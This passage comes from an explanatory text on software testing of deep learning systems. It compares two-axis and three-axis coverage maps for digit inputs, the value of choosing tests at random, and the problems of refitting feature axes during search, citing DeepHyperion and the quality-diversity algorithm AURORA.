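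Zohdinasab and colleagues similarly reduced the number of cells for digits by using three two-axis maps instead of one map with all three axes. With 25 bins per axis, the three maps have at most 1,875 cells in total, compared with 15,625 for the single map. As with t-way coverage, the drawback is that the separate maps don't show which combinations of values on all three axes have been covered.

Choosing some of the tests at random is a simpler precaution. If the tester in the example chose half of the second batch at random, those 500 tests would have a 92% chance of including at least one slant failure. They would also provide a less biased sample for fitting the next set of axes.

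None of these studies tested a combination of fitted and unfitted grids. TopoMap tries many projections but keeps only one, so it doesn't test the idea either.

### Refitting the axes as tests accumulate

Axes fitted to one system may not suit the next. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that a new driving agent or simulator may need different features, a different plane and retrained predictors. Detect's sensitivities may likewise not suit a retrained model. After any refit, the tester would have to rescore the old suite.

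Refitting during a search causes another problem. Zohdinasab and colleagues considered letting DeepHyperion's bin sizes change during a run but decided against it. Each change would alter which inputs compete for a cell, so the program would have to store every input it had generated and repeat the competition. The winners might also change completely, making the search unstable.

Antoine Cully's AURORA (2019), a search algorithm from robotics, changes its axes during the search. Like MAP-Elites, it is a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. It trains a dimension-reduction model, such as an autoencoder, on the behaviours found so far and uses the compressed variables as axes. As the search finds new behaviours, AURORA retrains the model and recalculates the positions of its stored solutions.

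In testing, this would let the grid gain an axis for a kind of variation absent from the first inputs. The new axis might not be related to failure, since an autoencoder could adapt to new pictures of roads and still have no axis for a small pedestrian.
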